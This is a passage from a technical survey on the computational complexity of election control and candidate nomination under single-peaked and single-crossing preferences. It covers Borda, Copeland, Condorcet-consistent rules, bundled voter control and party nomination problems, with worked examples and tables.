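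For weakCondorcet-consistent rules, each group may send several consecutive candidates on the axis to the final. The algorithm must guess the first and last of these candidates for each group, which divides the axis into up to nine regions. The running time is still polynomial, but the bound contains the sixth power of the number of voters and the fourth power of the number of candidates.

### Finding the winner in the first place

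Under some of these rules, even determining the winners is hard when preferences are unrestricted. The winner problem for Young, Dodgson and Kemeny elections is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP. Voter control is at least as hard, because with a budget of zero the chair's problem is to decide whether the preferred candidate p already wins. With single-peaked preferences, the winners under the Young, weakDodgson and Kemeny rules are the candidates from one middle voter's favourite to the other's, with voters ordered by where their favourites lie on the axis. This makes the rules easier to use, but it also removes an obstacle to controlling them.

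The strongYoung and Dodgson rules need separate arguments. Both elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. When there is none, the number of voters is even and the two middle voters have different favourites. Deleting one voter is enough to make either of these favourites the Condorcet winner. Every other candidate needs at least two deletions or cannot become the Condorcet winner this way, so strongYoung elects exactly these two. In the earlier example of six voters with the favourites a, a, b, d, d and e, strongYoung elects b and d, whereas Young also elects c.

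For Dodgson elections, Brandt and colleagues prove that every winner is a weak Condorcet winner and that changing at most two votes is enough to find each candidate's score. To make an unbeaten candidate x win, the algorithm looks for one voter who prefers all the tied rivals on x's left to x, and another who prefers all those on x's right. It moves x above these rivals in the two votes and chooses the pair of voters that requires the fewest swaps. For example, the votes bac and cba are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, and both b and c are unbeaten. Candidate b needs one swap, with c in the second vote. Candidate c ties with both a and b, so it needs two swaps in the first vote to pass them. Dodgson's rule therefore elects b but not c, which is why the rule is not among those that qualify.

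### What carries over to single-crossing elections

The 2014 results for single-crossing elections cover voter control under the Condorcet rule, which also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding strongYoung winners. The number of voters that must be deleted for a candidate to win is the shortfall s, or zero if the candidate already wins. The strongYoung winners are the candidates who need the fewest deletions.

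Brandt and colleagues state their general theorem only for single-peaked elections, but much of the argument also works for single-crossing ones. In single-crossing elections too, no candidate beats a middle voter's favourite, so a weak Condorcet winner always exists, and it is unique exactly when it is a Condorcet winner. The proof that the Kemeny, Schwartz and modified Nanson rules qualify for the theorem uses only the absence of majority cycles, and single-crossing elections have no such cycles either. The counting algorithm therefore solves voter control in single-crossing elections for all the qualifying rules in the unique-winner model.

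In the nonunique-winner model, counting first places is not enough to determine whether p wins. In a single-crossing election with an even number of voters, p is unbeaten exactly when there is no candidate that both middle voters rank above p. For example, p is unbeaten if the middle voters' rankings are apb and bpa, but loses to both a and b if they are abp and bap. To control the election by deleting voters, the chair can try every pair of voters as the future middle pair. For each pair that leaves p unbeaten, the chair deletes everyone between the two, then deletes voters from the larger side until both sides are equal.

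The algorithms for Dodgson winners and for partition of voters rely on the axis, and Brandt and colleagues prove them only for single-peaked elections.

### Why Copeland^α with α below 1 is different

With an odd number of voters, no head-to-head contest can tie, and every version of Copeland's rule elects the Condorcet winner of a single-peaked election. With an even number, the versions can differ because they give different numbers of points, α, for a tie. Suppose the votes are bac and cba. Then b beats a and ties with c, so it scores 1 + α, while c ties with both and scores 2α. The two scores are equal if α = 1, but if α is smaller, b wins alone even though no candidate beats c.

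The value of a tie then depends on which voters remain. Suppose three voters rank bap, bpa and pba, and the chair may delete one. The axis is a, b, p, with L = 2, P = 1 and R = 0, so p needs two deletions to become the Condorcet winner. One deletion makes p a weak Condorcet winner, and under Llull's rule p then shares first place whichever of the first two voters leaves. For smaller α, the choice matters:

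| Voter deleted | Score of b | Score of p |
|---|---|---|
| bap | 1 + α | 1 + α |
| bpa | 1 + α | 2α |

If the chair deletes the bpa voter, p ties with a as well as with b, and b wins alone.

The difficulty remains in the unique-winner model, because p can win alone under Copeland^α without being a Condorcet winner. Suppose the votes are bpac and pcba, which are single-peaked on the axis a, b, p, c. Then p beats a and c and ties with b, for 2 + α points, while b beats a and ties with p and c, for 1 + 2α.

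In a single-peaked election, a candidate who loses to some rival has a lower Copeland^α score than that rival, so only weak Condorcet winners can win. If some voter ranks p first, the chair can make p win by deleting s voters but not by deleting s − 2 or fewer. Counting therefore still settles the question unless the chair can delete exactly s − 1 voters, when the answer depends on the details of the rankings. If nobody ranks p first, deleting voters can never make p a Condorcet winner, so the chair has to rely entirely on ties.

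For unrestricted preferences, *Copeland Voting Fully Resists Constructive Control* (2007) shows that control by adding voters and control by deleting voters are both NP-hard for every α below 1. For single-peaked preferences, Yang (2020) listed both problems as open in *On the Complexity of Constructive Control under Nearly Single-Peaked Preferences*, and they seem to remain open. Yang and Guo, in *Controlling Elections with Bounded Single-Peaked Width*, proved that both are NP-hard for α below 1 under a slight relaxation of single-peakedness, in which candidates are divided into groups of at most two, every voter ranks the members of each group next to each other, and the preferences over the groups are single-peaked.

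## Why does voter control under Borda stay hard when preferences are single-peaked?

When preferences are single-peaked, every NP-hard problem of adding or deleting voters or candidates can be solved in polynomial time for plurality, approval voting and the Condorcet rule. But Yang proved in 2017 that constructive control by adding voters and by deleting voters both remain NP-hard under Borda. Yang described these as the first hardness results in single-peaked elections for an unweighted control problem under a natural voting rule. Faliszewski and colleagues had earlier found hard problems in single-peaked elections, but only when some votes count more than others.

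The result concerns only constructive control. The destructive problems are easy under Borda even for unrestricted preferences, so they stay easy on an axis.

### Exact Cover by 3-Sets

Yang's proofs reduce from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, which is also used to prove that voter control is hard under approval voting and Condorcet. Given 3κ items and a list of three-item sets, the problem is to decide whether κ of the sets cover every item exactly once.

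The problem stays NP-hard if every item belongs to exactly three sets, in which case the list has 3κ sets. With κ = 20, there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 20 of the 60 sets.

In the approval and Condorcet reductions, a voter could approve or demote any three items. When preferences are single-peaked, a voter's favourites must be next to each other on the axis, so the proof has to encode the three items some other way.

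### Adding voters: the construction

Each item x becomes a pair of candidates, L(x) and R(x), on opposite sides of the preferred candidate p. The axis is

L(3κ), …, L(2), L(1), p, R(1), R(2), …, R(3κ).

There are 2κ + 2 registered voters:

- 2κ + 1 who rank R(3κ) > … > R(1) > p > L(1) > … > L(3κ)
- one who ranks p > L(1) > R(1) > … > R(3κ) > L(2) > … > L(3κ)

There is one unregistered voter for each set, and the chair may add κ of these voters. Each voter ranks p first, then the pair for item 1, the pair for item 2, and so on outwards. Within the pair for item x, the voter ranks R(x) above L(x) if the set contains x, and L(x) above R(x) otherwise. Every such ranking is single-peaked, because each candidate after p extends the stretch of candidates already ranked by one place to the left or right.

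Under Borda, the gap between two candidates' scores on one ballot is the number of places between them. The first 2κ + 1 registered voters each put R(x) x places above p, and the last one puts R(x) x + 1 places below p. So R(x) starts with a lead over p of

(2κ + 1)x − (x + 1) = 2κx − 1.

The left-hand candidates never matter, because every voter, registered or not, prefers p to all of them.

Each added voter ranks p first and puts the pair for item x in places 2x and 2x + 1. R(x) takes the higher of these two places if the voter's set contains x and the lower if it does not, so p gains 2x − 1 points on R(x) in the first case and 2x points in the second.

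### Why only an exact cover succeeds

Suppose ties for first place count as winning, and the chair adds j voters, t of whom have sets containing item x. Then p gains 2xj − t points on R(x), and needs to gain at least 2κx − 1.

- If j is κ − 1 or less, p gains at most 2κx − 2x, which is too little even for x = 1.
- If j = κ, p gains 2κx − t, which is enough exactly when t is 0 or 1.

The chair must therefore use the whole budget and choose sets that share no items, so the chosen sets form an exact cover. Conversely, an exact cover has t = 1 for every item, so p ties with all the right-hand candidates for first place.

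To make the proof work for a sole winner, Yang moves L(2) up to third place, just behind L(1), on the last registered voter's ballot. This puts each R(x) one place further behind p on that ballot and reduces its initial lead over p to 2κx − 2. An exact cover now leaves p one point ahead of every R(x). If an item appears twice, some R(x) at least ties p.

Take six items, so that κ = 2, and the sets A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {3, 4, 5} and C = {4, 5, 6}. (The proof for adding voters doesn't need each item to be in exactly three sets.) The election has 13 candidates, six registered voters and three unregistered ones, and the chair may add two. The voter for A, for example, ranks

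p > R(1) > L(1) > R(2) > L(2) > R(3) > L(3) > L(4) > R(4) > L(5) > R(5) > L(6) > R(6).

| | R(1) | R(2) | R(3) | R(4) | R(5) | R(6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over p at the start | 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 23 |
| Points p wins back with A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Points p wins back with B | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Points p wins back with C | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Lead after adding A and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
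| Lead after adding A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Lead after adding B and C | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A and C are the only pair that covers all six items, and the only pair that lets p share first place. With A and B, item 3 appears twice and R(3) stays one point ahead of p. Adding all three voters would make p win easily, so the difficulty comes entirely from the limit on how many voters can be added.

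### Deleting voters

For deletion, Yang puts p to the right of all the pairs and adds 3κ dummy candidates beyond p:

L(3κ), …, L(1), R(1), …, R(3κ), p, d(1), …, d(3κ).

The 3κ voters who represent the sets now rank all the pairs first, from item 1 outwards, then p, then the dummies. This time a voter puts L(x) before R(x) if their set contains x. Each of these voters ranks R(x) 2h places above p, where h = 3κ + 1 − x, or 2h − 1 places above p if their set contains x.

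Another 2κ voters rank p first, then alternate dummies with right-hand candidates. This puts R(x) 2h places below p on 2κ − 2 of the ballots and 2h − 1 places below p on the other two. Without the dummies, R(x) would be only h places below p, and the points would not balance.

Since each item is in exactly three sets, R(x) leads p by

(3κ · 2h − 3) − (2κ · 2h − 2) = 2κh − 1.

Deleting a voter who ranks p first never helps p. Deleting a voter who represents a set reduces R(x)'s lead by 2h points, or by 2h − 1 if the set contains x. These are the same numbers as before, with h in place of x, so the chair can succeed with κ deletions exactly when there is an exact cover.

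Once the chair has deleted any κ of the voters who represent sets, p leads every left-hand candidate, which is all the proof needs. Yang also states that p leads them all from the start, but this is not true of L(1), for example.

### What Borda counts that other rules ignore

In the construction for adding voters, the chair chooses only among voters who rank p first. Under the Condorcet rule these voters would be interchangeable, so the chair would add as many as needed.

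Under r-approval, each of these voters would approve p, some complete pairs and, if r is even, one member of the next pair. The ballot would therefore show at most whether the voter's set contains one particular item. Under Borda, all 3κ memberships affect the scores, and each concerns a different rival of p.

A single-peaked axis with m candidates allows 2^(m−1) different rankings, which leaves enough freedom for ballots to represent any set of items. Yang's ballots do this with one choice between left and right per item. All the added voters in this election give p the maximum score, but the outcome still depends on the order in which they rank candidates far down the list.

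The hard elections are large, with 6κ + 1 candidates for 3κ items. With five candidates on an axis, only 16 single-peaked rankings are possible, so the chair only needs to decide how many voters with each ranking to add or delete.

### Single-dived preferences

Reversing every vote in a single-peaked election gives a single-dived election, in which each voter has a least-liked point on the axis and likes candidates more the further they are from it on either side. Residents voting on where to put a waste dump along a road might have such preferences. A given axis allows as many single-dived rankings as single-peaked ones, yet Yang proved that all four constructive control problems under Borda are in P for single-dived elections. The number of available rankings therefore cannot fully explain why voter control stays hard for single-peaked elections.

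The difference is how many rivals matter. In a single-dived election, at least one of the two candidates at the ends of the axis has the highest Borda score. To see why, we can number the candidates 1 to m along the axis and consider a candidate i who is not at an end.

- A voter whose least-liked candidate is to the left of i prefers everyone to the right of i to i itself. Candidate m therefore stands at least m − i places above i.
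- A voter whose least-liked candidate is to the right of i ranks only candidates from that side below i. Candidate m therefore stands at most m − i places below i.
- A voter who likes i least ranks m above i.

If there are at least as many voters of the first kind as of the second, m scores at least as much as i. Otherwise, candidate 1 scores at least as much as i, by the same argument from the other end. Yang also shows that i can tie for first place only if every voter ranks one end first and the other end last.

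A sole winner must therefore be an end candidate, and an end candidate wins alone exactly when it outscores the candidate at the other end. If p is at one end and q at the other, the chair sorts the voters by how many places they put q above p, and deletes from the top of the list. Suppose the axis is p, b, c, q and four voters rank qcbp, qpcb, pqcb and pbqc. They contribute 3, 1, −1 and −2 points to q's lead over p, so q is one point ahead. Deleting the first voter leaves p with 8 points, q with 6, and b and c with 2 each. The chair can add voters in the same way, starting with those who put p furthest above q.

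To add candidates, the chair tries every candidate who could become the far end q. For each q, the chair adds the new candidates x between p and q for whom N(p, x) − N(q, x) is largest, as in destructive control under Borda. If p is not at an end of the axis, the chair can still succeed by deleting everyone on one side of p.

If every vote is reversed, the candidate with the highest Borda score gets the lowest. The result therefore means that in single-peaked elections a chair can quickly work out how to use voter control to make p finish last, although working out how to make p finish first is NP-hard.

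### Ballots that rank only a few candidates

Voters who face a long list of candidates often rank only their favourites. Suppose each voter ranks their top t candidates. Yang considers three ways to extend Borda to such ballots. If a voter ranks b > c > d out of five candidates, b, c and d get

- 4, 3 and 2 points, and the other two candidates get none, or
- 3, 2 and 1 points, and the others get none, or
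- 4, 3 and 2 points, and the others get half a point each, the average of the remaining scores.

Yang's algorithms solve all four constructive problems in polynomial time for all three versions and every fixed t if the full rankings behind the ballots are single-peaked. The reason varies by problem.

When adding voters, the chair needs only ballots that rank p. Each such ballot ranks t consecutive candidates on the axis, so only the t − 1 candidates on either side of p can gain on it. At most t sets of t consecutive candidates contain p, and each can be ranked in 2^(t−1) ways, which gives at most t · 2^(t−1) kinds of useful ballot, or 32 for t = 4. Choosing how many of each kind to add is an integer program whose number of variables depends only on t, so the problem is FPT for the parameter t.

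By contrast, a voter whom the chair deletes may have ranked a stretch anywhere on the axis, possibly without p. Yang's algorithm works along the axis and tracks the points that deletions have taken from the last t candidates. Its running-time bound contains roughly nm, the number of voters times the number of candidates, raised to the power 3t − 1. The algorithm proves that the problem is in P, but the exponent is already 8 for t = 3, so it would be of little use to a chair.

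For candidate control, the neighbour lemma for plurality (the case t = 1) extends to larger t, where a candidate's score depends only on the t nearest candidates on either side. When deleting candidates, the chair tries each possible choice of p's nearest surviving neighbours, which fixes p's score, and then removes any rival who is still too strong.

Short ballots alone don't make control easy. Zhou and colleagues studied the same three scoring methods on ballots that rank at most t candidates, without assuming single-peaked preferences.

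| Ballots | Preferences | Constructive voter control | Constructive candidate control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top t | Unrestricted | easy for t ≤ 2, NP-hard for each t ≥ 3 | easy for t = 1, NP-hard for each t ≥ 2 |
| Top t, for fixed t | Single-peaked | easy | easy |
| Full rankings | Unrestricted | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Full rankings | Single-peaked | NP-hard | unknown |

The two candidate-control entries for short ballots use different models. In Yang's model, a voter whose favourite drops out moves the next candidate up into the ranking. In the model of Zhou and colleagues, the ballot becomes shorter, which is why their problem is easy for t = 1 even though candidate control under plurality is NP-hard.

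Single-peaked preferences thus make the chair's problem easier under Borda when ballots are short. Yang's hardness proof requires long ballots because it encodes item x at positions 2x and 2x + 1.

### Candidate control on an axis

Yang left open whether constructive control by adding or deleting candidates under Borda is hard for single-peaked elections with full rankings. Nobody seems to have settled the question since. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues cited only Yang's 2017 paper for Borda control in single-peaked elections, and Yang's 2020 overview covers only voter control.

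Neither technique used elsewhere applies directly to candidate control under Borda. The neighbour lemma fails because adding a candidate changes every candidate's Borda score, not just those of its neighbours. The reduction from Exact Cover encodes each set in a ballot that the chair may add or delete, but here the ballots are fixed and the chair adds or deletes candidates.

A newcomer x adds N(i, x) points to each candidate i, one for each voter who prefers i to x. If j lies between i and x on the axis, every voter who prefers i to x also prefers j to x, because single-peaked voters never rank j below both i and x. So N(j, x) is at least N(i, x), and on each side the newcomer gives most points to the nearest candidates. A hardness proof therefore can't let each newcomer favour an arbitrary group of rivals. But this pattern doesn't give an algorithm, since the chair must still find one set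 of newcomers that puts p ahead of every rival.

The complexity of manipulation under Borda is also partly unknown. According to Elkind and colleagues, when all votes must fit a given axis, one or two manipulators can work out in polynomial time how to make a candidate win, but the complexity for three or more is unknown. *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* (2025) notes that this question has been open for over a decade. Yang's theorem doesn't answer it, because manipulators may cast any single-peaked ballot, while the chair has to choose from existing voters.

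### Borda and single-crossing preferences

Even less is known about Borda control under single-crossing preferences. The polynomial-time algorithms for single-crossing elections in the previous sections come from *How hard is control in single-crossing elections?* (Magiera and Faliszewski, 2016), which covers plurality, Condorcet and a version of approval voting and leaves other rules to future work. Elkind and colleagues' survey reports no result for Borda control in this domain either, so both voter and candidate control appear to be open.

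Yang's reduction cannot settle the single-crossing case, because the elections it produces are generally not single-crossing. Suppose three sets are pairwise disjoint. For any item x in one of them, only that set's voter, among the three, prefers R(x) to L(x). Each voter therefore disagrees with both of the others on some pair of candidates, which is impossible for the middle voter in a single-crossing order. Every exact cover of nine or more items contains three such sets.

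A hardness proof would therefore need to represent sets differently, with far fewer distinct rankings available. Some Borda problems are known to be easy in this domain. Elkind and colleagues report polynomial-time algorithms that cover Borda under both single-peaked and single-crossing preferences, for forms of bribery in which the price depends on how far a voter's ranking changes.

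## When do the restrictions fail to help, or give opposite answers?

Under Borda, voter control is as hard with single-peaked preferences as without them. In principle, single-peaked preferences can make an easy problem hard. When voters join in groups, or when parties choose nominees, single-peaked and single-crossing preferences can give opposite answers.

### Can a restriction make a problem harder?

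A restriction cannot make control by adding or deleting voters or candidates harder if the voting rule depends only on the votes. Single-peaked elections are a subset of all elections, and the chair has the same options in them whether or not the axis is given. An algorithm for the general problem therefore also solves the restricted one.

Manipulation is different because manipulators write their own ballots. In the single-peaked version of the problem, their ballots must fit the axis too, so they lose some options, and one of these may have guaranteed success. Faliszewski and colleagues designed a voting rule to show that this can happen. Voters cast approval ballots, and three of them are manipulators who want a given candidate to win. The rule has three cases:

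- If there are at most two candidates, they all win.
- If there are more candidates and the ballots fit no axis, they all win.
- If there are more candidates and the ballots fit an axis, the rule reads the alphabetically first candidate's name as a logical formula. All candidates win if some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula and at least one voter approves nobody. Otherwise nobody wins.

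Without the restriction, the manipulators always succeed. They choose any three candidates a, b and c and cast ballots approving {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. On any axis, one of the three lies between the other two, and the ballot approving only the outer two skips it. No axis therefore fits all the ballots, so every candidate wins.

If the ballots must fit an axis, the manipulators cannot do this. The best they can do is have one of them approve nobody, which works exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so manipulation is now NP-complete as well.

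The difficulty here is finding out who has won, because counting the votes in a single-peaked election under this rule may require solving the same logical problem. The unrestricted manipulators succeed only because they can avoid that problem. Faliszewski and colleagues call the rule "highly unnatural" and conjecture that no existing natural rule behaves this way.

For natural rules, Faliszewski and colleagues found that whether the restriction helps can depend on the number of candidates. Under 3-veto, each voter gives a point to everyone except their bottom three candidates. They proved that if some votes count more than others and a coalition of manipulators must cast votes that are single-peaked along a given axis, the coalition's problem is easy with up to four candidates, NP-hard with five and easy again with six or more.

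- With four candidates, each voter gives a point only to their favourite, so the manipulators all vote for p.
- With five candidates, each ballot gives points to two neighbours on the axis. If p is in the middle, every manipulator who helps p must also help the candidate just to its left or just to its right. If both of these lead p by half the coalition's total weight, the manipulators have to split into two groups of exactly equal weight. Finding such a split is NP-hard.
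- With six candidates, each ballot gives points to three neighbours. If p is third from the left, the manipulators should all vote for the first three candidates. This gives nothing to anyone on p's right, and the two candidates on p's left cannot overtake p because every ballot that includes either of them also includes p.

### Adding voters in groups

In the usual control problem, the chair adds voters one at a time. But a television advertisement may reach a whole group of voters, or one person may persuade several friends to vote. *Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (Bulteau, Chen and colleagues, 2014) models this with a bundling function κ, which assigns to each unregistered voter x a bundle κ(x) of unregistered voters that includes x, its leader. The chair picks at most k leaders, and everyone in their bundles joins the election. A tie for first place counts as a win.

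If the bundles can be arbitrary, no restriction on preferences can make the problem easy. It is W[2]-hard for the parameter k even with only two candidates, and every two-candidate election is both single-peaked and single-crossing. The proof encodes the problem of covering n items with k sets. Each item becomes a voter who prefers p. Each set becomes a voter who prefers the rival g and whose bundle also includes the voters for the set's items. There are n − k registered voters, all of whom prefer g. If the chair picks k sets, g ends up with n votes, so p needs the votes of all n items. (Item voters are useless as leaders, since each of them brings along two more supporters of g.)

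Bulteau and colleagues therefore also study bundles of like-minded voters. Under a full-d bundling function, κ(x) contains exactly the unregistered voters whose rankings differ from x's on at most d pairs of candidates. If d = 0, each bundle consists of voters with identical rankings, and the plurality problem is easy because the chair can pick the largest bundles of p's supporters.

For larger d, the two restrictions give opposite answers. Under both plurality and the Condorcet rule, the problem is W[1]-hard for the parameter k when preferences are single-peaked, even if d = 1, but it is in P for every d when preferences are single-crossing.

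### Why bundles stay hard on an axis

The hardness proof starts from a network of points and links and asks whether some h points touch at least ℓ links. This problem is W[1]-hard for the parameter h. The election has candidates p and w, and two more candidates aᵢ and cᵢ for each point i. (The version here leaves out some candidates that the proof does not need.) The axis is

cₙ, …, c₂, c₁, p, w, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ.

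Each voter's ranking is a variation on p > w > a₁ > c₁ > a₂ > c₂ > … > aₙ > cₙ. Swapping p with w, or any aᵢ with its cᵢ, keeps a ranking single-peaked on this axis, and a voter can make any combination of these swaps. There are h + ℓ registered voters, who all swap only p and w, so w starts with h + ℓ votes and p with none. The unregistered voters are:

- for each point i, a voter who swaps aᵢ and cᵢ
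- for each link between points i and j, a voter who swaps aᵢ with cᵢ and aⱼ with cⱼ
- for each link, a blocker who makes the same two swaps and also swaps p and w

With d = 1, a point voter's bundle contains that voter and the voters for all the point's links, and everyone in it votes for p. A link voter's bundle contains the link voter, the voters for its two end points and the blocker, who votes for w. The blocker's vote cancels one of the votes that p gains, so the chair never needs a link voter as a leader. If the chair picks h point voters, p gets h votes plus one for each link that these points touch, so p ties with w exactly when the points touch at least ℓ links.

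For example, let five points form a row with four links between neighbours, and let h = 2 and ℓ = 4. Then w starts with six votes, and the chair may choose two leaders.

| Leaders | Votes for p | Votes for w |
|---|---|---|
| points 2 and 4 | 6 | 6 |
| points 2 and 3 | 5 | 6 |
| point 2 and the link between 4 and 5 | 6 | 7 |

The chair can win only by choosing points 2 and 4. Points 2, 3 and 4 all have bundles of three voters, but a chair who starts with point 3 cannot win, because any second bundle either overlaps with the first or is too small. In larger networks, the chair still has to find bundles that overlap little, and the network determines how they overlap.

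The problem stays NP-hard even if no point has more than three links, in which case no bundle contains more than four voters.

As in the Borda proof, single-peaked voters can make many independent choices between left and right, which is enough to encode any network. Single-crossing preferences rule out this independence. The voters for points 1, 2 and 3 are each the only one to swap their own pair, so none of them can come between the other two in a single-crossing order.

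### Why bundles are easy when the voters line up

When voter v lies between voters u and w in a single-crossing order, the number of pairs on which u and w disagree is the number for u and v plus the number for v and w. Each bundle consists of the unregistered voters who differ from some voter x on at most d pairs, so it is an unbroken stretch of the unregistered voters. The unregistered voters who rank p first also form an unbroken stretch.

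Under plurality, a bundle that lies entirely within p's stretch brings only votes for p. The chair may also need a bundle that crosses the left end of the stretch, but never more than one. Suppose the chair chooses two such bundles. If one contains the other, the smaller adds nothing. Otherwise, the bundle that starts further left also ends further left, so it adds no supporters of p whom the other lacks, and the chair can drop it. The same holds at the right end.

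Bulteau and colleagues' algorithm tries every choice of these two outer bundles. For each choice, it uses the remaining budget to cover as many of p's other supporters as possible with bundles from inside the stretch. This means covering points on a line with a limited number of intervals, which takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of unregistered voters.

Under the Condorcet rule, the middle voter of the final election must rank p first (or both middle voters, if the number of voters is even). The algorithm guesses which bundles contain the middle voters and how many voters join on each side of them, then looks for the fewest bundles that produce these numbers. Its running time is bounded by O(n⁶) for n voters in total, so it is practical only for small electorates.

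### Parties that nominate one candidate each

Under plurality, control by adding or deleting candidates is easy along an axis. The situation changes when the candidates belong to parties and each party must nominate exactly one of them. Parties often choose with an eye to the other nominees. Cechlárová and Schlotter (2026), in *Necessary President in Elections with Parties*, cite the replacement of Joe Biden by Kamala Harris before the US presidential election of 2024. Two problems arise:

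- Possible President: can a given party win for some choice of nominees by all the parties?
- Necessary President: does a given nominee win whatever the other parties do?

Under plurality with unrestricted preferences, Possible President is NP-complete and Necessary President is coNP-complete, meaning that deciding whether its answer is "no" is NP-complete. When preferences are single-peaked, Necessary President can be solved in polynomial time, but Possible President remains NP-complete.

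Necessary President is easy for much the same reason as destructive control. To show that a nominee p can lose, we only need to find one rival c who can get more votes. By the neighbour lemma, the scores of p and c depend only on their neighbours among the nominees, and there are at most four of these. An algorithm can try every rival and every choice of these neighbours. It then checks that each remaining party has a member who does not stand between p or c and one of its chosen neighbours. These parties can choose independently, since only the scores of p and c matter.

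Possible President requires p to do at least as well as every rival at once. Suppose voters and candidates are points on a line, and voters prefer nearer candidates.

| Position | Candidate | Voters at this position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | p | 4 |
| 9 | s | 2 |
| 10 | q | 3 |
| 20 | r | 3 |
| 21 | t | 2 |

If neither s nor t runs, q and r get five votes each and p gets four. If both run, p wins with four votes to three each for q and r. A chair who could add two candidates would add both to make p win. But if s and t belong to the same party, only one can run. Nominating s leaves r with five votes, and nominating t leaves q with five, so p cannot win.

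The algorithm for adding candidates moves along the axis and keeps track of only the last two candidates it has chosen. With parties, it would also have to keep track of which parties have already nominated someone. If a party has members in two distant places, the choices there depend on each other, like clauses of a logical formula that share a variable. Possible President therefore stays NP-hard under plurality even when preferences are both single-peaked and single-crossing, and Misra proved in 2019 that parties of two members are enough for hardness. Cechlárová and Schlotter report that Misra also found a polynomial-time algorithm for Necessary President under single-crossing preferences, so the two restrictions give the same answer for both problems.

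The restriction does help when there are few parties. With t parties of at most s members, there are at most sᵗ combinations of nominees to try. Misra showed that the problem, parameterized by t, is W[1]-hard in general but FPT when voters and candidates are points on a line.

### When each party has its own stretch of the axis

Possible President under plurality becomes easy if the members of each party are next to each other on the axis. An algorithm can then go through the parties from left to right, and its decisions about one party don't affect which nominees are available to the next.

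Faliszewski, Kaźmierowski and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Equilibrium Nominations in Presidential Elections*, showed that voters don't even have to agree on the order of candidates within a party. They call preferences party-aligned single-peaked if the parties have a common order and each voter's ranking is single-peaked on some axis that puts the parties in this order. Voters may arrange the members of each party as they like. For example, let party A have members a₁ and a₂, let party B have the single member b, and let three voters have these rankings:

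- a₂ > b > a₁
- a₁ > b > a₂
- a₁ > a₂ > b

These votes are not single-peaked, because each voter ranks a different candidate last. They are party-aligned, because the second voter can place a₂ to the left of a₁ and the other two can place a₁ to the left of a₂, with b always on the right. Party A loses the first voter to b if it nominates a₁, and the second if it nominates a₂.

Whoever the parties nominate, the resulting election is single-peaked, with the nominees in the order of their parties. By the neighbour lemma, each nominee's score therefore depends only on the nominees of the two neighbouring parties, so both Possible and Necessary President can be solved in polynomial time.

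The same paper studies whether a party can win when the other parties also choose their nominees strategically. A set of nominees is a Nash equilibrium if no losing party could win by nominating another of its members. For party-aligned preferences, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether an equilibrium exists. The same question is NP-hard if voters and candidates are points on a line but parties may be scattered along it, even though points on a line give a much narrower class of preferences than single-peaked ones. The problem is tractable for party-aligned preferences because each party keeps to its own stretch of the axis.

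### Nominations under head-to-head rules

With unrestricted preferences, Possible President is also hard under many rules that compare candidates head to head. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* proves that the problem is NP-complete for any fixed number of voters that is at least three under Copeland^α or at least four under maximin, even if no party has more than two members. Cechlárová, Rothe and colleagues (2026) prove the same for any fixed number of at least three voters under the Schulze rule, which the Wikimedia Foundation and several Pirate Parties have used. This rule measures the strength of a chain of majority wins by its narrowest margin. Candidate a wins if, for every rival b, the strongest chain from a to b is at least as strong as the strongest chain from b to a.

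With two voters, however, both Schulze problems are solvable in linear time. One candidate beats another only if both voters agree, so majority wins cannot form a cycle. If some u beats p, no chain of wins leads back from p to u, so p does not win. If nobody beats p, no chain leads to p, so p wins. Therefore p can win exactly when every other party has a member who does not beat p, and p wins regardless of the nominations exactly when no member of another party beats p.

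This argument uses only the absence of cycles in majority wins, so it also works for single-peaked and single-crossing elections with any number of voters. Llull's rule and maximin elect exactly the unbeaten candidates in these elections, so the same test applies to them. If p has to win alone, every other party needs a member whom p beats. When preferences are single-peaked on an axis, nomination becomes easy under these three rules but stays NP-complete under plurality.

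Copeland^α with α below 1 is again an exception. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* proves that Possible President is NP-complete under these rules even with two voters and parties of at most two members. Any two rankings are single-crossing, so the result also holds for single-crossing preferences. It does not settle the single-peaked case, because two rankings need not be single-peaked on a common axis. The difficulty comes entirely from pairwise ties, since with an odd number of voters and single-peaked or single-crossing preferences, p wins exactly when every other party nominates someone whom p beats.

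Necessary President is often easier than Possible President even when preferences are unrestricted. Cechlárová and Schlotter prove that it is in P under Borda, maximin and Copeland^α for every α. Under Borda, the method for destructive control by adding candidates also solves Necessary President if the algorithm instead picks one member from each of the other parties.

Under r-approval, the problem is coNP-complete even if no party has more than two members. The argument for plurality on an axis seems to extend to r-approval for any fixed r, since a candidate's score then depends only on the r nearest nominees on each side. Cechlárová and Schlotter leave structured preferences under rules other than plurality to future work.

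### Helping a coalition and a favoured party

Barr and colleagues study parliamentary elections in which the chair has a target for a coalition's share of the seats and may have a second target for one favoured party's share of the coalition's votes. The table covers all four ways to add or delete parties. "On a line" means that voters prefer nearer parties, which Barr and colleagues call symmetric single-peaked preferences.

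| Action | Coalition target, any preferences | Coalition target, on a line | Both targets, any preferences | Both targets, on a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding coalition parties | W[2]-hard | easy | W[2]-hard | depends on the input |
| Adding opposition parties | impossible | impossible | W[2]-hard | depends on the input |
| Deleting coalition parties | impossible | impossible | W[1]-hard | depends on the input |
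| Deleting opposition parties | W[1]-hard | easy | W[1]-hard | depends on the input |

A new opposition party can't add votes to the coalition, so it never helps the coalition reach its target, but it can increase the favoured party's share of the coalition's votes. Suppose the favoured party has 30 of 100 votes and its partners have 40, and the chair wants the coalition to have at least 50 votes, half of them for the favoured party. Initially, the favoured party has only 43% of the coalition's votes. If a new opposition party takes ten votes from the partners, the coalition still has 60 votes, and the favoured party has exactly half of them.

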